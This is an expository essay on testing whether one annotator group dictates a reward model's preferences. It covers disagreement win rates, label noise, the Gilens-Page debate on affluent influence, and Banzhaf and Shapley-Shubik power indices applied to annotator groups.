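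In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) converted the scores of seven reward models into probability distributions over the answers to 493 survey questions, and compared these with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. The groups' order of closeness was similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, although the models came from several developers. A group's closeness to one model is therefore weak evidence that the group's labels shaped that model. The comparison also averages over all the questions, including those on which the groups hardly differ, so it doesn't isolate the questions on which they disagree.

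*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) found that an off-the-shelf reward model matched 52% of Mexican participants' preferences and 64% of South African participants' preferences, with five other countries in between. But the participants had rated different conversations, so the gap could come from the conversations rather than the countries' preferences.

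Oh and colleagues then selected the comparisons on which a country's participants contradicted the model. This suited their aim of training models for particular countries, but a tester can't define contested comparisons this way, because every country would by definition lose all of its selected comparisons. The tester has to identify contested comparisons from the groups' labels alone.

### Disagreement over safety between demographic groups

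Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied groups defined by gender, age, education and ethnicity. They used DICES-350, a dataset of 350 conversations with a chatbot, in which 123 people judged whether each of the chatbot's responses was safe. They fitted a short list of rules for each group that predicted the group's majority verdict from the content of the conversation. They then looked for rules that appeared in one group's list but not another's.

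In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules of women, white raters, Generation Z and college-educated raters captured fewer of these disagreements. Oesterling and colleagues note that these were the largest groups in their categories, so their rules were close to the majority's.

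For this comparison, Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a list of rules to the overall majority vote, but they don't report how often these rules matched each group's judgement when groups disagreed. The rules can only mark a response as unsafe, so the analysis covers disputes in which a group is stricter than the majority but not those in which it is more lenient, whereas a disagreement win rate would count both.

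### Datasets that keep annotators' identities

Most preference datasets can't support the test, either because they discard the annotators' identities or because only one person judges each item.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Information about annotators | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Identity, country and demographics | Good, if each group has enough members on a prompt |
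| MultiPref | 2 crowdworkers and 2 experts | Which pool they belong to | Two groups only, with many ties |
| DICES-350 | 123 | Demographics | Large panels, but only 350 conversations and no pairs of responses |
| HateXplain | 3 | No demographics | Individual annotators only |
| PRISM | 1 | Detailed demographics | Groups never judge the same item |
| HH-RLHF | 1 | None | Unsuitable |
| HelpSteer2 | Combined scores only | None | Unsuitable |

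*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators chose the best of four responses, so the data doesn't show how they would rank the other three.

Zhang and colleagues also found that responses sampled from the same model often express a narrow range of values. They classified the values expressed in responses from 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from a model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. If all the responses to a question about grief are secular, religious and secular annotators have no chance to disagree about religion. A win rate therefore applies only to the kind of responses in the test set, and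 a tester who uses ordinary samples may miss the disputes that matter most to a group. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead prompted a model to write several responses at once, each expressing different values.

When too few members of a group have rated an item, a tester could try to predict how other members would have rated it. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted people's ratings of offensive text from their demographics and their answers to a survey about online content. This reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. An error of 0.69 could easily reverse a close group preference, so predicted labels are a poor substitute for recruiting more annotators.

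### Noisy labels

Annotators make mistakes, and many have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same person's ratings of two very similar items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the time when their stated preference was secretly swapped.

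Noise distorts a disagreement win rate especially badly because it creates false disputes. Suppose that groups A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 comparisons and that the model always follows A's real preference. A panel of three people represents each group, and each person's label misstates the group's preference 20% of the time, so the panel's majority is wrong about 10% of the time. About 81 of the 100 real disputes still appear in the data, but the mistakes add about 168 false ones. A wins nearly all of the real disputes but only half of the false ones, so its win rate is 66%. Although the model always follows A, A appears to have no more influence than one of three equal groups under majority rule. With nine people per panel, A's win rate would rise to 87%.

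The tester can estimate how high a model would score if group A alone decided its behaviour by recruiting a second panel from group A and counting how often it sides with the first panel on the contested comparisons. In the example with three people per panel, the second panel would score about 63%. A model that scores 66% therefore agrees with the first panel at least as often as a second panel from A would.

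Noise can also skew ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a tester can't correct for it by treating one demographic group as less reliable. Removing inconsistent annotators also changes which comparisons count as contested, so it makes sense to report win rates with and without them.

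Repeated labels help to separate noise from real disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that single labels from anonymous annotators can't do this. An even split could come from two firm camps, from people who answer at random, or from people who have no preference but must choose. If some annotators judge the same comparison twice, the tester can subtract the rate at which individuals contradict themselves from the rate at which different people disagree. For example, if different annotators disagree 40% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 15% of the time, the 25-point gap reflects stable differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, and the method assumes that annotators don't repeat their first answer from memory.

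Asking annotators the same question twice won't expose a mistake they make consistently. In DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues found raters who marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. These raters would give the same answer both times, and their group could appear to lose disputes over safety when they had only misunderstood the instructions. To find such errors, the tester has to read a sample of the contested comparisons and ask annotators about them.

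## Why a majority group can look like a dictator

Suppose a tester has dealt with the noise in the labels and finds that the model sides with group A on 91% of contested comparisons. It is tempting to conclude that A dictates the model's behaviour. In steps, the reasoning is:

1. The model sides with A on nearly all contested comparisons.
2. If A were a dictator group, the model would side with A on all of them.
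3. Therefore A is a dictator group.

Step 1 is a measurement and step 2 is true by definition, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. It would follow only if nothing except a dictatorship could make A win so often. A might have an ally that usually shares its preferences, or it might tend to want what the model would have done anyway. A also loses occasionally, and unless labelling errors explain those losses, they disprove an exact dictatorship.

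### Winning and making the difference

A group succeeds on a comparison if the verdict matches its preference. It is pivotal if changing only its preference would change the verdict. The political philosopher Brian Barry drew this distinction in 1980 and called success that owes nothing to the voter's own power "luck". The economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano later applied the distinction to voting rules in general. They call a voter "decisive" if she is pivotal in a single vote. In the definition of a dictator, a decisive group is instead one that prevails at every profile.

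Under majority rule among three groups, A, B and C, if all three prefer y, they all succeed and none is pivotal, because any one of them could switch without changing the verdict. If A and B prefer y and C prefers y′, A and B succeed and each is pivotal.

A tester can observe a group's success directly, but whether the group was pivotal depends on what the model would have done under a profile that never occurred. The disagreement win rate counts only successes, so it can't distinguish influence from luck.

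### An alliance that wins 91% of disagreements

Suppose three groups, A, B and C, have equal weight under majority rule. A and B agree on 90% of comparisons. C's preferences are independent of theirs, so C agrees with each of them half the time.

| Pattern | Share of all comparisons | Winners under majority rule | Winners if A is a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45% | All | All |
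| A and B against C | 45% | A and B | A and B |
| A and C against B | 5% | A and C | A and C |
| B and C against A | 5% | B and C | A |

The groups disagree on 55% of comparisons. Under majority rule, A and B each win 91% of these (50 of the 55 percentage points), while C wins 18%. Yet the rule treats all three groups alike, since swapping any two groups' preferences would leave every verdict unchanged. C wins less often because neither A nor B regularly agrees with it when the groups disagree.

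If winning 91% of disagreements made A a dictator, B's record would make B one too. But two groups that ever disagree can't both be dictators, so a 91% win rate doesn't show that A is one.

If A were a dictator, the win rates would be 100% for A, 82% for B and 9% for C. These are close to the majority-rule figures, and in a small sample the two rules can look identical. With 20 contested comparisons, there is a 15% chance that A never stands alone and so wins every comparison under plain majority rule.

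The example also shows that a group can get its way much more often than it influences the outcome. Counting unanimous comparisons, A gets its way 95% of the time but is pivotal only in the 50% of comparisons where B and C disagree. C gets its way 55% of the time and is pivotal 10% of the time. Given the groups' preferences in this example, A is pivotal more often than C, but a dictator would be pivotal in every comparison.

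### The stand-alone test

As before, only the comparisons on which A stands alone can distinguish the two rules, because A would win all of them as a dictator and none under majority rule. Here they make up only 5% of all comparisons, so a random sample would need about 1,180 comparisons to include the 59 required for the 5% limit on A's loss rate. A tester can save effort by looking for prompts on which A and B are likely to disagree. This doesn't bias the test towards either rule, as long as the tester chooses the prompts without looking at the model's verdicts.

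Comparisons on which A stands alone are rare, so labelling errors can obscure how often A wins them. Suppose A really is a dictator, but its panel's majority misstates its preference on 5% of comparisons and the other panels make no mistakes. Some comparisons on which all three groups agree will then look as if A stands alone, and the model will appear to side against A on each of them. A would win only 68% of its apparent stand-alone comparisons. The tester should therefore have a second panel from A label these comparisons before counting them.

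A group's win can also mislead. Training counts individual labels, so a united group can outvote two divided ones. If every member of A prefers y, and 60% of each of the other two equally large groups prefer y′, then y still gets 60% of the labels. A wins against the majority of both other groups, even though its labels carry no extra weight. With three groups of equal size, this can't happen if more than 75% of each opposing group prefers y′, so those are the comparisons to use.

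### When one group supplies most of the labels

If the tester had counted A and B as a single group, that group would have two thirds of the weight. It would have no preference when A and B disagreed, and it would win every dispute with C, so an ordinary alliance would be recorded as a group that never lost.

The same thing happens whenever one group votes as a bloc and supplies more than half the labels. If the 60% bloc in the earlier example consists of 60 of 100 annotators, majority labels make it a dictator group even though every annotator's label counts equally.

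This result follows from a property that many theorists want in a voting rule. Xiao and colleagues list this property, pairwise majority consistency, as desirable. It requires that if the majority votes on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the rule returns that ranking. When more than half the annotators share a ranking, it wins every pairwise vote, so the rule must return it. Any rule with this property therefore makes a united majority a dictator at the level of groups.

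There is a good case for calling the majority a dictator, because the other 40 annotators can't change any verdict, however they label. It makes no difference to them whether one person or 60 people always overrule them. Tocqueville similarly feared that American democracy could become a "tyranny of the majority". The comparison also matters in practice, because the developer is paying for 40 people's labels that have no effect on the outcome.

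Unlike Arrow's dictator, a single voter who needs nobody's agreement, the bloc has power only if enough of its members stay together. If 11 of the 60 switch sides, the bloc's position loses 49 to 51. More generally, if a group supplies a share w of the labels and everyone else opposes it, it wins only when more than 1/(2w) of its members agree. This threshold is 83% for a group with 60% of the labels and 98% for one with 51%.

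The choice of group is also arbitrary. About 92% of people were born outside January, and under majority labels they too would be a dictator group whenever they all agreed, only because the group is so large.

Both readings are correct, but they concern different voters. A report on a model should state that A is a dictator group because it is a majority bloc, and that no annotator has more than one vote. It should also show that A's members agree with each other much more than with outsiders, which is presumably not true of people born outside January. The reason for A's control matters because it determines what would end it. A bloc that has control because it is a majority loses its guarantee of control when its share of the labels falls below half. If the model still follows A after that, there must be a reason other than A's majority.

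### The same dispute in political science

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether affluent Americans decide what their government does. Much of the argument is about the difference between getting the policy they want and influencing the decision. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed policy change. They estimated support among people at the median income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, to represent economic elites. They then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

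Support among average citizens and support among elites each predicted policy when taken separately. Gilens and Page then put both groups and organised interests in one regression, to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the one for elites fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. Raising elite support from 20% to 80% increased the predicted chance that a policy was adopted from 18% to 45%. The same increase among average citizens left it at about 30%.

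Gilens and Page accepted that average citizens often get the policies they want. They argued that this happens because citizens usually want the same things as the elite, which makes them "coincidental beneficiaries" of the elite's influence. They called this "democracy by coincidence" and insisted that actual influence matters. In the terms used above, average citizens often succeed but are rarely pivotal.

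However, they also wrote that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, checked this claim about success against the same data. Majorities of the two income groups took opposite sides on 185 proposals, and the median-income side got its way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, reached the same count, with 98 wins for the rich and 87 for the middle, and described the result as nearly a coin flip.

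Branham and colleagues also tabulated outcomes with a third group, people at the 10th income percentile. Their counts allow a stand-alone test:

| Group opposed by both others | Proposals | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 145 | 78 | 54% |
| Middle | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Poor | 167 | 77 | 46% |

A dictator would have won every time. All three groups favoured 881 of the proposals, but 529 of those failed, so none of the groups dictated policy.

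Two groups can match outcomes equally often without having equal influence. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) illustrates this with a table of 16 policies and two groups. Each group's preference matches the outcome on 10 policies, and each group wins 5 of their 10 disagreements. But policies that group A favours pass three times as often as those it opposes (3 in 8 against 1 in 8), while policies pass a quarter of the time whether group B favours them or not. B matches so many outcomes because it usually opposes change and most proposals fail.

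Something similar happened in the real data. The next table, again from Branham and colleagues' counts, gives the share of proposals that became policy.

| | Middle against | Middle in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Rich against | 143 of 616 (23%) | 20 of 78 (26%) |
| Rich in favour | 40 of 107 (37%) | 385 of 978 (39%) |

Proposals were adopted about 14 percentage points more often when the rich supported them than when the rich opposed them, whatever the middle wanted. The middle's support made a difference of only about 2 points. The middle still won 47% of disputes because it was more often the side opposing change, and 67 of its 87 wins were proposals that failed. So the critics' counts fit Gilens and Page's view that the rich had more influence, although 14 points is far below the 100 points expected if the rich were a dictator.

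The evidence for this difference is weak. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the two ranges overlap. The true uncertainty is larger because, as Bashir points out, the dataset repeats some issues, with at least nine questions about NAFTA. The cells also contain different policies, so comparing them doesn't show what would have happened to one policy if the rich had changed their minds.

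The regression is also disputed. The two groups' measured support had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir ran a simulation and argued that when groups are this similar, the method often gives citizens a coefficient near zero even if they have substantial influence. Gilens replied that correlation makes estimates less precise without biasing them, and that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets in a way that shrank the citizens' coefficient. Bashir also found that swapping the two groups' coefficients hardly changed how many policy changes the model predicted correctly, so predictive accuracy may not show which group has more influence when the two nearly always agree.

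The regression and the counts also measure different things. Branham and colleagues found that the regression result came mostly from proposals on which majorities of both groups agreed. When both favoured a change, it passed 44% of the time if the rich were keener and 35% if the middle class was. A count of disputes leaves these proposals out, and it would likewise not detect a group of annotators that widened the gap between two scores without changing which response came first.

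### What disagreements alone cannot measure

Gilens had also tried to separate the middle from the rich by studying only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), objected that even on issues where the two groups differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle. The two groups usually liked the same policies most, even when their levels of support differed.

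Enns goes further in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) and argues that the restriction itself made policy appear unresponsive to poorer people. The restricted sample combines policies that the rich liked more than the poor did with policies that the poor liked more. Policies in the first set passed more often, but by construction they tended to have less support among the poor. Pooling the two sets can hide a positive relationship between poor people's support and adoption that exists within each set, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show which income group's preferences policy follows.

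A simple model shows why the problem carries over to annotator groups. Suppose the verdict depends on the sign of

a × s_A + b × s_B + other influences,

where s_A and s_B are the groups' preferences, coded +1 or −1, and a and b measure their influence. Whenever the two groups disagree, s_B = −s_A, and the groups' part of the sum becomes (a − b) × s_A. If a and b are equal, this is zero whether both groups have great influence or none. Contested comparisons therefore show which of two groups has more influence, but not how much either has. Unanimous comparisons supply the missing information, because there the groups contribute (a + b) × s_A.

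Other influences can also produce the outcomes one group prefers, even when nobody is responding to that group. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a political example in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026). Political differences between American states follow the views of richer voters more closely than those of poorer voters. Richer voters' opinions could therefore predict what politicians do even if politicians weren't responding to those voters. Gelman still thinks rich people have more influence, and Enns agrees that the very richest probably do, but neither thinks these surveys can measure it.

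### Checks before calling a group a dictator

Political scientists can't rerun Congress with different public opinion, but a developer can retrain a model. Retraining is expensive, though, and an auditor can rule out many false alarms first:

1. Compare the group's record with what other rules would give. The auditor can apply majority rule and a dictatorship by A to the recorded preferences and calculate every group's win rate under each. If majority rule fits the model's verdicts as well as a dictatorship does, there is no case for a dictatorship yet.
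2. Report the stand-alone comparisons separately, with their number. A second panel should confirm A's preference on each one, and the other groups should oppose it clearly.
3. Put the unanimous comparisons back in. If the model often contradicts all the groups at once, none of them is a dictator, however well A does in disputes.
4. Sort the comparisons by content, for example by which response refuses the request, and make a two-by-two table like the one for the rich and the middle. If the model refuses about equally often whatever A prefers, A's wins come from the model's own leaning. Muhumuza and colleagues' hate speech classifier shows how large such differences can be. On disputed posts it matched the majority 74% of the time when the majority had chosen "hate speech", but only 45% when the majority had chosen "offensive".
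5. Work out A's share of the labels on the contested comparisons and how united its members are. If the share multiplied by the proportion who agree is above one half, A would win by numbers alone under majority labels, and "majority bloc" is the more informative name.
6. Change the labels and retrain. A dictator's verdicts should survive any change in the other groups' preferences and reverse when its own preferences reverse. Until someone has tried this, the auditor can say that A's record is consistent with a dictatorship, but not that A is a dictator.

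## Power indices for annotator groups

A group that wins most disagreements may be pivotal in few of them, and a tester can't tell how many from a single profile. Game theorists use power indices, which average how often a voter is pivotal over many possible profiles. They devised the indices for councils and parliaments, where the voting rule is written down. The arithmetic is the same for annotator groups, but the tester has to discover the rule by training models on altered labels.

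### Pivotality and the Banzhaf index

When annotator groups compare two responses y and y′, S is the set of groups that prefer y, and the rest prefer y′. Game theorists call S a coalition, though its members need not have coordinated. The value v(S) is 1 if the model then scores y higher and 0 if it scores y′ higher. A group g outside S is pivotal if v(S ∪ {g}) differs from v(S), which means that the higher-scoring response changes when g alone switches from y′ to y.

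With n groups, g could join any of 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. The Banzhaf index averages the change in the verdict over all of them:

Bz_g = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {g}) − v(S)]

Under an ordinary voting rule, an extra supporter never makes y lose, so each bracket is 1 if g is pivotal and 0 otherwise. The index is then the share of possible combinations of the other groups' votes in which g decides the verdict. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, equivalently describes it as the probability that g is pivotal if each group independently prefers y with probability one half. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

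The Banzhaf index also appears in the theory of Boolean functions, which, like voting rules, turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it alone flips the output when all the inputs are random. Influence equals the Banzhaf index if changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) computes the index with the algebra that engineers use for switching circuits.

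Under these assumptions, power and success are almost interchangeable. Napel gives the formula

probability that g gets its way = 1/2 + Bz_g/2.

For three equal groups under majority rule, the index is 1/2 and each group gets its way 75% of the time. A tester could calculate a group's power from its win rate if the groups' preferences were independent and evenly split. But in the earlier example, where groups A and B agreed on 90% of comparisons, A got its way 95% of the time under the same rule, and the formula would have overstated its power.

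### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. Imagine that the groups come out in support of y one at a time, in random order. At some point the verdict switches to y, and the group whose arrival switches it is the pivotal one. The index is the share of all n! orders in which that group is g. Written over coalitions, with s for the number of groups in S, it is

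SS_g = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {g}) − v(S)].

The Shapley-Shubik index uses the same bracketed terms as the Banzhaf index but weights them differently. With five groups, Banzhaf gives each of the 16 coalitions of the other four groups a weight of 1/16. Shapley-Shubik gives 1/5 each to the empty coalition and the coalition of all four, but only 1/30 to each coalition of two. The groups' Shapley-Shubik values always add up to 1 under an ordinary voting rule.

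Napel illustrates the difference with five voters who hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where 51 votes are needed to win. The Banzhaf index is 0.69 for the largest voter, 0.31 for the second largest and 0.19 for each of the other three. The corresponding Shapley-Shubik indices are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.12.

The Shapley-Shubik index can also be interpreted in terms of probability, an interpretation that *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) credits to Straffin. Every group prefers y with the same probability p, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Some comparisons are then lopsided and others close, and any two groups agree two thirds of the time instead of half. According to the study, EU governments' preferences are similar rather than independent. Annotators' preferences probably are too, since many comparisons set a good answer against a plainly bad one.

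There is still a case for Banzhaf. Felsenthal and Machover (2005) argue in *Voting power measurement* that researchers have long confused influence over a decision with a share in a fixed payoff. Annotator groups aren't dividing a prize, so their influence need not add up to 1. As a rough guide, Napel recommends Banzhaf when an outsider puts yes-or-no proposals to the voters without reacting to their preferences, and Shapley-Shubik when the voters' preferences shape the proposals. Most labelling is closer to the first case, because annotators judge responses they had no part in writing. It moves towards the second when a developer samples new responses from a model that earlier labels have changed.

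### Two ways to divide the labels

Suppose groups A, B and C each vote as a bloc and the model follows the majority of the pooled labels. The table shows the share of labels for y and the resulting verdict under two ways of dividing the labels among the groups.

| Groups that prefer y | A 51%, B 29%, C 20% | A 49%, B 31%, C 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%: y′ | 0%: y′ |
| A | 51%: y | 49%: y′ |
| B | 29%: y′ | 31%: y′ |
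| C | 20%: y′ | 20%: y′ |
| A and B | 80%: y | 80%: y |
| A and C | 71%: y | 69%: y |
| B and C | 49%: y′ | 51%: y |
| All three | 100%: y | 100%: y |

A's Banzhaf index is the share of combinations of B's and C's preferences in which adding A to the groups that prefer y changes the verdict. There are four combinations: neither prefers y, only B does, only C does, or both do. In the 51/29/20 column, adding A changes the verdict from y′ to y in all four, so A's index is 4/4 = 1. Adding B or C never changes the verdict, so each has an index of 0. A is also pivotal in all six orders of arrival, so the Shapley-Shubik indices are the same.

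In the 49/31/20 column, A changes the verdict only when exactly one of the other groups prefers y. This happens in two of the four combinations of their preferences, so A's Banzhaf index is 1/2. The same count gives 1/2 for B and for C. The group that arrives second decides the verdict, and each group arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3.

Moving two percentage points of the labels from A to B thus halves A's Banzhaf index. It also raises C's index from zero to the same value as A's, though C still supplies 20% of the labels. Napel makes the same point with a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. These figures assume that everyone in a group gives the same label, and by the threshold given earlier, a group with 51% of the labels has to be almost unanimous to prevail alone.

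With three blocs and no exact ties, either one bloc has more than half of the labels and holds all the power, or any two blocs together have more than half and all three hold equal power. A developer who wanted the groups' power to be in the ratio 5:3:2 therefore couldn't achieve it by adjusting their label shares. The inverse power problem is the search for weights that produce a chosen distribution of power. Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz (2026) propose a variant of the Banzhaf index that they consider especially suited to this problem, and use the 21-member board of Ontario County, New York, as their case study.

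### Votes without power in Nassau County

Banzhaf became known for his analysis of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York, where some members had votes but no power. In 1964, the board's six members had 115 votes between them, and a motion needed 58 to pass.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead 1 | 31 | 27% | 1/2 |
| Hempstead 2 | 31 | 27% | 1/2 |
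| Oyster Bay | 28 | 24% | 1/2 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 18% | 0 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 2% | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 2% | 0 |

Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, enough to pass a motion. If only one of them was in favour, the three smallest members could raise the total to at most 56, which was not enough. The three smallest could therefore never change the outcome with their combined 25 votes. In lawsuits that began in 1965, Banzhaf argued that the three largest members shared all the power equally.

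Nassau County's Board of Supervisors later adopted a weighted voting method that Banzhaf had devised, according to the complaint in the federal lawsuit *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993).

An annotator group in North Hempstead's position, with 18% of the labels, would look well represented in a table of annotators' backgrounds, yet under pooled majority it might have no effect on any verdict. The two Hempstead members had 62 votes together, so if they had always voted alike, the town of Hempstead would have been a dictator.

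### Reading a dictator off an index

A dictator group has an index of 1 and every other group has an index of 0, because the dictator is pivotal at every line-up of the others and no other group is ever pivotal. Conversely, a group with an index of 1 is a dictator. No bracket in either formula can exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if every bracket is 1. This means y wins at every line-up in which the group prefers it and loses at all the others.

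A near-dictator has a Banzhaf index just below 1. By the formula for success, a group that loses in 1% of equally likely profiles has an index of 0.98.

The index describes one comparison at a time. An average of 0.6 over many comparisons could mean that a group decides 60% of them outright and has no effect on the rest, or that it is pivotal 60% of the time on each. Doctors who dictate the medical answers would be an example of the first case. A tester should therefore report the spread of values as well as the average, and state what happened to the labels on the other comparisons, since those labels also affect each verdict.

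Some authors divide the Banzhaf values by their sum so that they add up to 1. Napel warns that the values then lose their meaning as probabilities. For trained models, the division can also make a group look like a dictator when it isn't one. Suppose the base model fixes the verdict on 98 of 100 comparisons and group A decides the other two. A's average index is 0.02 and every other group's is 0. Dividing by the sum raises A's value to 1, even though A decides only 2% of the comparisons.

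A neural network may not score y higher when more groups support it, and if support sometimes lowers the score, the bracketed terms can be −1. An inverse dictator has a Banzhaf index of −1 but an influence of 1, because influence doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

A player's positive and negative effects can also cancel. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, gives an example with three players in which v(S) is 0 when S contains nobody or everybody, and 1 otherwise. A player who joins an empty coalition changes the outcome from 0 to 1, and a player who joins the other two changes it from 1 to 0. Every player's Banzhaf value is therefore 0, although each player changes the outcome in half of the coalitions it could join.

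Influence has the opposite weakness, because a group can have an influence of 1 without being a dictator, whereas a signed value of 1 is enough to identify one. If y won whenever an odd number of groups preferred it, any group could always reverse the verdict by switching, so all would have an influence of 1 and none would be a dictator.

### From voting bodies to training data

Machine-learning researchers applied these indices to training data before the question of dictator groups arose. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley, which treats individual training examples as the players. The value of a coalition is the performance of a model trained on those examples alone, and each example receives its Shapley value, which generalizes the Shapley-Shubik index. Data Banzhaf, which Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed a few years later, gives every coalition equal weight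 instead.

The choice of weights matters because training is random. Suppose five groups are the players and each training run adds an independent error with the same variance to the measured outcome. Shapley's formula puts 40% of its weight on two of the 16 comparisons between coalitions, so errors in those few runs strongly affect the estimate. The variance of a group's estimated value is about 1.7 times as large under Shapley as under Banzhaf.

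Data values would be straightforward to calculate for whole annotator groups, but they would measure something different from voting power, because data valuation leaves out the groups outside a coalition, whereas in a vote those groups oppose it.

In the 49/31/20 split, suppose that A prefers y, that B and C prefer y′, and that the base model favours y′ without any labels. The model sides with y when trained on A's labels alone, on A's and B's, or on A's and C's. It sides with y′ when trained on any other combination, including all three. The Banzhaf values of the groups' labels, measured as contributions to the verdict y, are 3/4 for A and −1/4 each for B and C, whereas each group's index as a voter is 1/2. A has the highest data value even though the model sides with y′ when trained on all the labels, and the negative values for B and C show only that their labels push the model towards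 y′.

The same caution applies to work on ensembles, collections of classifiers that vote on each prediction. In Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, a coalition of classifiers is worth 1 if most of its members vote for the correct class, 1/2 if there is a tie, and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the Banzhaf values depend only on the number of classifiers that are right (n₊) and wrong (n₋):

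- for each correct classifier, [C(n, n₋) + 1]/2ⁿ;
- for each incorrect classifier, −[C(n, n₊) − 1]/2ⁿ,

where n is the total number of classifiers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two classifiers are right and one is wrong, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/4. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of classifiers instead of doubling with each new one. On their largest two-class datasets, Sarpe and colleagues needed less than a second where sampling methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

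These formulas would also apply to annotators who each have one vote when the majority decides the label. But they measure contributions to correct predictions, and a contested preference has no correct answer. They also cover only equal votes, so they can't treat a bloc with 51% of the labels as a single voter.

Naudot and colleagues compare the indices by the principles that each one satisfies. For annotator groups, the main ones have these meanings:

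- Efficiency: the groups' values add up to the value of all the groups together.
- Symmetry: two groups that always have the same effect receive the same value.
- Null player: a group that never changes the outcome receives 0.
- Anonymity: renaming the groups changes nothing.

| Index | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
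| Owen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Owen value adapts the Shapley value to players who belong to larger unions, such as annotator groups that work for the same company. The leave-one-out index measures only the effect of removing a group from the full set.

A test for a dictator needs the null player principle, because otherwise a group without any effect could appear to have power. It doesn't need efficiency, which requires the indices to add up to a fixed total. In the worked example, the three Banzhaf indices add up to 1 when A is a dictator and to 1.5 when any two groups can win. The sum is higher in the second case because two groups are pivotal at once at some profiles, and a fixed total would hide this.

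### The objection that votes are not coin flips

Critics of the Banzhaf index object to its assumption that voters decide independently and at random. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tests this assumption against election results. If it held, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so large states would have much closer elections than small ones. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the margin varied with the number of voters raised to the power −0.16, far from the predicted −0.5. Elections to American legislatures and national elections in Europe also departed from the prediction.

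Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. When they simulated presidential elections without such swings, by recentring each year's results and shuffling congressional districts between states, the exponent was −0.494. They criticise Banzhaf-type measures but treat Shapley-Shubik separately, as an index of how voters divide the gains from winning.

The objection applies to annotators because they share languages, instructions and cultural assumptions. In the earlier alliance example, A, B and C each have a Banzhaf index of 1/2 under majority rule. But A and B agree so often that C is pivotal in only 10% of comparisons, while A and B are each pivotal in 50%. The 10% figure, rather than the index, measures how often C's labels change a verdict in practice.

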